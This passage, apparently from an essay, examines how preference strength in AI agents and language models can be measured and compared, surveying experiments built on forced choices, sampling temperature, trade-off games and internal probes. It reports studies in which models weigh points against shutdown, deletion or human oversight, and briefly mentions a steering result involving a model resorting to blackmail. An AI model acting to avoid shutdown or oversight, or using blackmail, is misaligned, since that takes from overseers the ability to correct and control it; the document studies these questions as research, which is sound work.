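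Edgeworth accepted this kind of conclusion. He compared distributing wealth to distributing fuel among engines that differ in efficiency, and argued that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more. He used supposed differences in capacity to justify the privileges of rank, of talent and of men over women. Better measurements could have refuted these prejudices, but his rule would still favor whoever turned out to make the finest distinctions.

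### What happens as the noise approaches zero

People's thresholds vary only within limits, but a developer can set an artificial agent's temperature as low as they like. Here is how many just noticeable differences lever A is ahead of lever B when A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.

| Temperature | A's lead in thresholds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 910 |

Suppose choosing x gives a reward of 1 to each of a thousand agents with a temperature of 1, and choosing y gives a reward of 1 to a single agent with a temperature of 0.001. If we divide each reward by the agent's temperature, the two options tie. If the developer then halves the single agent's temperature, y wins by two to one. Philosophers call a being whose interests outweigh everyone else's in this way a utility monster, and here the developer can create one by changing a single setting.

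The theorem doesn't apply at a temperature of zero, because it requires every threshold to be positive. Even one agent without noise makes Consistency impossible to satisfy. That agent prefers even the tiniest improvement in what it receives, so society would have to prefer it too, and u₀ would have to rise by more than δ₀ for an arbitrarily small change. This contradicts the assumption that u₀ has no jumps. If neither society nor anyone in it had a threshold, the axiom would require society only to agree with each individual about that individual's own share, which would leave the weights undetermined. The method therefore can't compare two pure reward maximizers, the kind of agent for which the size of rewards seemed meaningless to begin with.

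A defender could reply, as Ng does in his 1997 paper, that nobody is infinitely sensitive. Everyday observation and psychology support this for humans. It is also true of computers, in a sense, because they store numbers with limited precision, so a program that always takes the highest-valued option can still fail to distinguish two very close values. But switching such a program from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers would shrink its threshold, and so increase its moral claim, by a factor of about 8,000. We could instead impose a minimum threshold, below which extra precision doesn't count, but whoever chose it would be deciding how much nearly noiseless agents matter.

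Argenziano and Gilboa address a related worry, that people would misrepresent their thresholds to get more weight. They answer that someone can pretend to notice fewer differences than she does, which would lower her weight, but she can't pretend to notice differences she can't detect. This is a good reply about people, whose senses set a limit. It doesn't help with a developer who lowers α, because the agent then really does choose more consistently.

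Counting thresholds is not the only rule open to manipulation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about putting different utilities on a common scale, notes that no such rule is immune to lying unless it lets one party decide everything or sometimes picks an outcome that could be improved for someone at no one else's expense. Counting thresholds is unusual in that the developer can increase an agent's weight without limit and without deceiving anyone.

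Those who follow Edgeworth more closely have a stronger defense. He counted perceivable increases in pleasure, and Ng allows the unit to be either a perceivable increase in happiness or a noticeable difference between goods. Lowering the temperature α makes an agent's choices more consistent, but there is no reason to think it divides the agent's pleasure into finer steps. If only pleasure counts, then, changing α does not create a utility monster.

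This defense gives up what made the method attractive for artificial agents. Argenziano and Gilboa's main point was that choices alone are enough to compare people, but choices don't reveal steps of pleasure unless we already know how the two are connected. A system with preferences but no feelings has no steps of pleasure to count, so the method would assign it no weight.

### Different agents, different yardsticks

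Even with equal temperatures, two agents may not have comparable thresholds. Luce's δ is the lead that either of two options needs before an agent prefers it to the other, so it is the same in both directions. A KL penalty breaks this symmetry. Suppose a model is trained with β = 1 from a reference model that gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. The rare answer must earn 3.3 more reward than the common one for the trained model to give it 75% of the time. The model gives the common answer 75% of the time even when that answer earns 1.1 less.

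The average of 3.3 and −1.1 is 1.1, the threshold the model would have with a uniform reference. So an observer who could vary the rewards and retrain the model each time could correct for the asymmetry. The finished model's choices alone aren't enough to do this, for the same reason that they aren't enough to separate habit from desire.

The set of available actions causes a similar problem. An entropy bonus makes the log-odds depend on how many actions are available later, and adjusting the temperature for the number of actions makes the threshold differ between states.

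A defender can reply that people's thresholds also vary with circumstances, and that experimenters handle this by testing everyone under the same conditions. We could do the same for artificial agents by offering each a single choice between the same two options, with no later decisions. This would remove the differences in action sets but leave the differences in reference models and temperatures, which developers choose for reasons such as faster learning or more varied answers.

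### Equalizing the range or the variance

We could also compare agents without using their noise. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines rules that make some statistic equal across all utility functions. Range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Variance normalization rescales utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across the options. Both rules need ratios of utility differences, which we can get from an agent's choices between lotteries even if the agent has no noise.

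This table shows how far A is ahead of B under each rule when they are the only options and their rewards are 1 and 0.

| Unit | Temperature of 1 | Temperature of 0.001 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just noticeable differences | 0.91 | 910 | No finite value |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviations | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A nearly deterministic agent gets no extra weight from range or variance normalization, and a developer gains nothing by lowering α.

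The paper argues for normalizing by variance rather than range, mainly for weighing moral theories that someone is unsure about, though the mathematics is the same for people. It objects that range depends only on the best and worst options. Suppose there are 100 options. One agent values half of them at 0 and half at 1. Another values one at 0, one at 1, 49 at 0.49 and 49 at 0.51. Both have a range of 1, so normalizing by range leaves their values unchanged. In a dispute over two ordinary options, the first agent can then have 50 times as much at stake as the second (1 against 0.02), and it will nearly always get its way. Normalizing by variance reduces this to about seven times as much, because the first agent's values are divided by a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second's by only 0.07.

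Both rules depend on which options we include. If we add a third lever, C, with a reward of −9, A's lead over B falls from 1 to 0.1 in units of range and from 2 to 0.22 in standard deviations. The log-odds between A and B don't change, so the lead in thresholds stays at 0.91. A developer who can't increase an agent's weight through its temperature might instead increase it by removing terrible outcomes from the list. The paper recommends a fixed probability distribution over every option an agent might ever face, which would prevent this, but people would have to agree on one distribution for everyone.

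The larger difference is that the paper judges the rules by how well they give each party an equal say, and leaves open whether they describe how strong anyone's preferences are. A society might cap the influence of a utility monster out of fairness while agreeing that the monster wants things more than anyone else. Range normalization gives an agent that mildly prefers one wallpaper to another the same total stake as an agent choosing between rescue and torture, if those are the only options each has. That may be a fair way to divide influence between agents we can't compare, but it makes their strongest preferences equal by definition.

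## What do measurements of preference strength in language models show?

We need a language model's utilities before we can count its just noticeable differences or equalize its range. Researchers usually have the model choose between two options many times, then infer the utilities from how often it picks each. They have found fairly consistent rankings but learned much less about how strong the preferences are. One reason is that whoever runs the model can change the apparent strength with a single setting.

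### From repeated answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Each model answered 20 times per pair, ten in each order. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected about 9,000, favoring those whose utilities seemed close.

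They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles the logit model but has normally distributed noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it picks x 92% of the time. Multiplying every μ and σ by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the unit is again a convention. Mazeika and colleagues' fitted means run from about −3 to 3. Because σ differs between outcomes, these means can't be expressed as multiples of a single noise level either.

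*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version that sets σ to 1 for every item, so a utility difference of 1 always means that the model chooses the item with higher utility 76% of the time. If a second model had the same preferences and half the noise, its fitted utilities would be twice as large. Stronger preferences and lower noise also both raise the paper's decisiveness score, which is 0 for a model with no leanings and 1 for one that always follows a stable ranking.

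Researchers test a fit by using it to predict choices they left out of it. With σ at 1, a model that picks x over y 76% of the time and y over z 76% of the time should pick x over z 92% of the time. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted about 92.0% of the pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had set aside, compared with 50.3% for random guessing. Accuracy was higher for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. But a prediction counted as correct if it matched the option the model picked more often. Any other utilities with the same order would have scored just as well, so the 92.0% is evidence for the ranking but not for the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

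Lotteries provide better evidence about the differences between utilities. A 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of lotteries came closer to their expected utilities as models became more capable. Choice frequencies and lotteries are separate ways to estimate the same ratios of utility differences, so this closer agreement gives some support to comparing utility differences within one capable model.

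They also calculated exchange rates between goods by fitting a curve of the form a·ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, then finding amounts of two goods with equal utility. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Changing the noise rescales both curves equally, so it doesn't change the exchange rate, just as it didn't change the commuter's price of 20 cents for a minute of travel.

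A developer can also train the strength of preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues simulated six citizens for each question and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the citizens did. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A 4–2 vote gives a training target of 67%, so the strength of the resulting preference reflects how divided the six simulated citizens were.

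### The sampling temperature

A language model computes a score for every possible next token. The program that runs it divides the scores by the sampling temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities, so

log-odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B)/T

Suppose the scores are 3 for A and 2 for B.

| T | Log-odds of A | How often the model answers A | Estimated utility gap with σ at 1 |
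|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 1.67 |

The network is the same in both rows, but the estimated gap almost doubles (in a logit model it would exactly double). At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the highest score, so the gap has no finite estimate.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1. When they tried other temperatures on two models, the fitted utilities correlated above 0.99 with the originals. Doubling every utility would leave that correlation unchanged, so the check supports the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps but couldn't have detected a change in overall strength.

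A lower temperature can even make a preference look weaker, because models sometimes favor a label. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Suppose a model's scores are higher by 1 for x and by 2 for whichever option is labeled A. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of choosing x are 3 when x is labeled A and −1 when it is labeled B, so the model picks x 95% and 27% of the time, an average of 61%. At 0.5, it picks x 99.8% and 12% of the time, an average of 56%. At 0, it always answers "A", so the average is 50%.

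Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders improved the fit of their utilities. GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but had a definite preference when the money was $1,000 or $10,000. This pattern fits their interpretation, but a habit of answering "A" that outweighs a mild preference would also produce it. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages would recover the mild preference in the example, although researchers need the model's probabilities to do that reliably.

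The formula is exact only when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons in writing first, the temperature also affects that reasoning, so lowering it won't necessarily make the final choice more consistent by the amount the formula gives.

### A scale with a zero

In *AI Wellbeing* (not the Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini paper of the same title), Ren and colleagues (2026) asked about experiences instead of states of the world. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the method. Ren and colleagues put two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They did this with 56 models and again fitted an average and a standard deviation for each experience.

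Such choices depend only on differences, so they can't show whether a model's experiences are all good, all bad or mixed. To address this, Ren and colleagues estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. On their scale, positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to jailbreak the model (to get around its safety training) −1.63. They report that models tried to end bad experiences when they could, so the zero point has some connection to behavior.

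With a fixed zero, we can no longer add a constant to every utility, though we can still multiply every utility by a constant. Ratios of the scores themselves are therefore meaningful. For example, a jailbreak attempt is 4.9 times as far below zero as a tedious task. But these ratios are very sensitive to where the zero is. If the zero were 0.3 lower, the two scores would be −1.33 and −0.03, a ratio of 44, and three kinds of conversation that now count as bad would count as good.

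Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated with the utilities from paired choices at 0.47 on average, and the agreement was better in more capable models. Williams objects that both measures might reflect preferences without any pleasure, beliefs about how an assistant would feel, or role-play. Someone who thinks that preferences matter without feelings can accept the first possibility, but the other two are still a problem for them, because a model could judge accurately which of two conversations an assistant would enjoy more without preferring either.

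Ratios between ratings are also hard to interpret. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses on a scale from −50 to 50. The ratings followed a curve, which became straighter when a model rated many outcomes together. The relative size of two ratings therefore depends on what else is on the list. According to the paper, the limits of the scale might also have caused some of the curvature, since they leave little room for very large outcomes.

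### What a model gives up

Scientists test how much an animal wants something by making it harder or more unpleasant to get. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) adapted this test to language models with a game in which the highest-scoring choice came with a stated amount of pain. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced the pain with consequences that an AI system might care about.

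In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Picking 3 also brings a reduction in computing power, restrictions on its capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. They collected 50 answers at each level from eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and consequence, and fitted

log-odds of picking 3 = a + b·severity

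Because the noise is logistic and there is no further normalization, b is the change in log-odds per step of severity. The model switches at a severity of −a/b, where it picks 3 half the time. Suppose a is 3 and b is −0.5, so the model switches at 6. If it never picks 1, halving the sampling temperature doubles a and b, which leaves the switch point at 6 but raises the chance of picking 3 at a severity of 4 from 73% to 88%. The switch point measures a trade-off, which the noise doesn't affect, while b combines the strength of the preference with the noise.

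Mikaelson and colleagues found a statistically significant link between severity and choice in 23 of the 48 combinations. In 15, the switch point fell within the range they tested. But with 550 answers per combination, even a slight tendency can be statistically significant, so they also classified the patterns by size and stability. Only five combinations showed what they considered meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

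This is weak evidence that models have strong preferences about shutdown or deletion, but it isn't good evidence that they are indifferent either, because the prompt included the goal of maximizing points. A model that always picked 3 may have been following that instruction.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks and one had criticism. In some sessions, the model had 200 coins, and each visit cost 20 coins for the favorite topics, 2 for criticism and 10 for either of the other rooms. In others, the model earned coins for each visit instead, including 2 for the favorite topics and 20 for criticism.

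Tagliabue and Dung compared behavior directly and didn't fit utilities, so the strength of a preference in their experiment is most naturally measured in coins. In the reward sessions, a model that still chooses its favorite topics over criticism gives up 18 coins per visit. But each condition had only one set of prices, so the experiment could show whether prices changed the model's behavior but not how many coins it would take to change its choice. The measure also depends on how much the model wants coins.

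Tagliabue and Dung found that models' stated preferences correlated reliably with where the models went, though more clearly for some models and conditions than for others. In a separate experiment, they reworded the prompts for a well-being questionnaire without changing the meaning, and the models' answers changed.

Evidence conflicts on whether fitted utilities predict what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead reports a gap between utilities and behavior. It fits a Thurstonian model separately for each language model and topic, and shifts the utilities so that they average zero. A negative utility there means only that an outcome falls below the average for the list,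 whereas for Ren and colleagues it means that the outcome is bad.

### Estimating the noise itself

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses the logit model with expected utilities to estimate a language model's inverse temperature, which he calls its sensitivity.

Choices reveal only the product of sensitivity and the utility differences, so Helzner fixes the ends of the utility scale in advance and estimates the utilities in between. Helzner can then measure how consistently a model follows expected utility and test whether that consistency changes with the settings. But this measures noise only relative to the gap between the two ends, so it doesn't separate desire from noise.

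Helzner tested the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying the sampling temperature to change how consistent their choices were. Each model sorted insurance claims and bet on urns containing an uncertain mix of balls. He found a structured effect of temperature in only two of the four combinations of model and task, although the formula for next-token probabilities suggests there should be one in all four. He may have had too little data to detect the others, or the models' choices may not fit the expected-utility formula well enough.

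In simulations, realistic amounts of data gave good estimates of sensitivity but little information about the model's beliefs or the utilities between the two ends of the scale. Adding choices with known probabilities narrowed the uncertainty about those utilities by less than 1%. Helzner therefore limits his conclusions to comparisons within one experimental design and doesn't rank the two models.

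### The same outcomes, five ways of asking

These studies differ in their models, outcomes and questions, so we can't tell why their results disagree. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied only the method of asking, which he calls the instrument. He asked the same eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, memory loss and free time, using five instruments. He used Mazeika and colleagues' forced choice, and he also asked each model to predict its own choice. In two other instruments, he raised the severity of an outcome until the model stopped collecting points, describing severity in numbers in one and in words in the other. In the fifth, he asked directly for an exchange rate.

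The instruments produce utilities, switch points and rates, which have different units, so Hung standardized each model's scores within each instrument. This removes the overall strength of a model's preferences. His results therefore show only which outcomes a model accepts more readily than others and the relative sizes of those differences.

Hung found that 87.6% of the variation between models' profiles depended on the instrument. The same calculation gave an average of 27.8% on simulated data with no instrument effect. Forced choice and self-prediction agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), and the two severity instruments agreed well (0.86). But forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with severity in numbers and −0.29 with severity in words. Hung can't rule out that an error in orienting the severity-in-words scale caused the negative correlation.

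This helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues found such stable utilities. They varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, but always asked for a choice between two described outcomes. Noise may not affect exchange rates, but Hung also cites work by Trhlik and coauthors in which the rates that models gave changed by a median factor of 2.47 with the deployment context.

The 87.6% applies only to differences between models, and the models were also fairly similar. Averaged over the instruments, the profiles of the five models in the main analysis correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.95. Some differences were reliable, especially in how readily models accepted human oversight. But Hung found no stable difference between models for four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation.

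Hung left three models out of the main analysis because they gave too many unusable answers. One was Claude, which refused 18.4% of the questions and answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. He estimates that measuring a single model's profile to the standard usually expected for decisions about individuals would take about 38 instruments.

### Reading preferences from inside the network

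Measuring the network's internal activity could avoid sampling, because the network computes this activity before the program picks a token. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity values with weights fitted to predict some other quantity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activity its description produced. The probes did little better than chance in small models, but in larger ones they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices.

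Ren and colleagues did the same in 12 models for conversations, including tasks that the models liked or disliked. Their probes predicted 82.9% of choices, compared with 84.6% for the directly fitted utilities. Williams notes that the probes used activity from before the model was asked to compare anything, so the information was already there.

A probe still gets its unit from sampled answers, because researchers train it on utilities fitted to those answers. If they sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and kept σ at 1, the utilities in the earlier example would nearly double, and the probe would learn the larger numbers. The model's internal activity has no natural unit, because in many parts of a network one could multiply a signal by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten without changing the model's behavior.

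Other researchers have looked for internal directions without fitting them to stated preferences. Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues in which a small model learned to navigate a maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The two emojis produced nearly opposite patterns of activity in the model, and the same patterns tracked success and failure on unrelated problems such as math. Adding the penalty pattern to the model's activity made it refuse and backtrack more often, even in a copy that had never been exposed to the maze. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work.

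These patterns affect behavior, but to measure preference strength, they would also need to make the model seek some things and avoid others. Williams finds little evidence of this so far. For instance, Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding either a "happy" or a "sad" pattern made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to resort to blackmail. Researchers could test preference strength more directly by measuring how much of a pattern they must add to reverse a choice. This could show, without any sampling, which of two preferences in the same model is harder to reverse.

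### Comparing one model with another

The table lists what sets the unit in each study and what its results can support.

| Study | Noise model | Normalization | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Normal, separate σ for each outcome | Conventional scale, about −3 to 3 | Order, and some ratios of differences within a model |
| *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* | Normal | σ set to 1 | Order and consistency |
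| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Normal | Average of 0 for each model and topic | Order |
| Ren and colleagues | Normal, separate σ for each experience | Estimated zero point | Order, and ratios within a scale if the zero is right |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Logistic | None (log-odds per step of severity) | Prices in points within a model |
| Tagliabue and Dung | None | None (coins) | Order, and whether prices change behavior |
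| Helzner | Logistic | Ends of the utility scale fixed | Changes in consistency within one design |
| Hung | Differs by instrument | Standardized for each model and instrument | Profiles, not overall strength |

None of these studies supports the claim that one model wants something more strongly than another. The AI Wellbeing Index comes closest. Ren and colleagues use it to compare models by the share of their experiences that are not confidently negative. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that Grok 4.2 scored highest among the leading models and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, and that larger models generally scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. But the index counts bad experiences without measuring how bad they are. Two models could get the same score even if one disliked its bad experiences ten times as much. If "confidently" depends on the noise,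 a less noisy model could also score lower without disliking any of its experiences more.

Models may also interpret the same prompt differently. Mazeika and colleagues point out that their prompts don't specify a starting point, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign a low utility to a cure. They found little distortion from this in practice, but they don't consider utilities from different models perfectly comparable.

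Average confidence, the rate at which a model picks its more frequent choice, keeps some information about overall preference strength. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and tended to rise with model size. The program that answered at random still scored 58.7%, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. A larger model might be more confident because its preferences are stronger or because its choices are less noisy. For example, a model that picks one option nine times as often as the other at a temperature of 1 would pick it 81 times as often at 0.5, if it answers immediately and doesn't favor a label. Even at the same temperature, confidence wouldn't be a comparable measure of preference strength across models, because a smaller KL coefficient in training can also increase the gaps between a model's scores.
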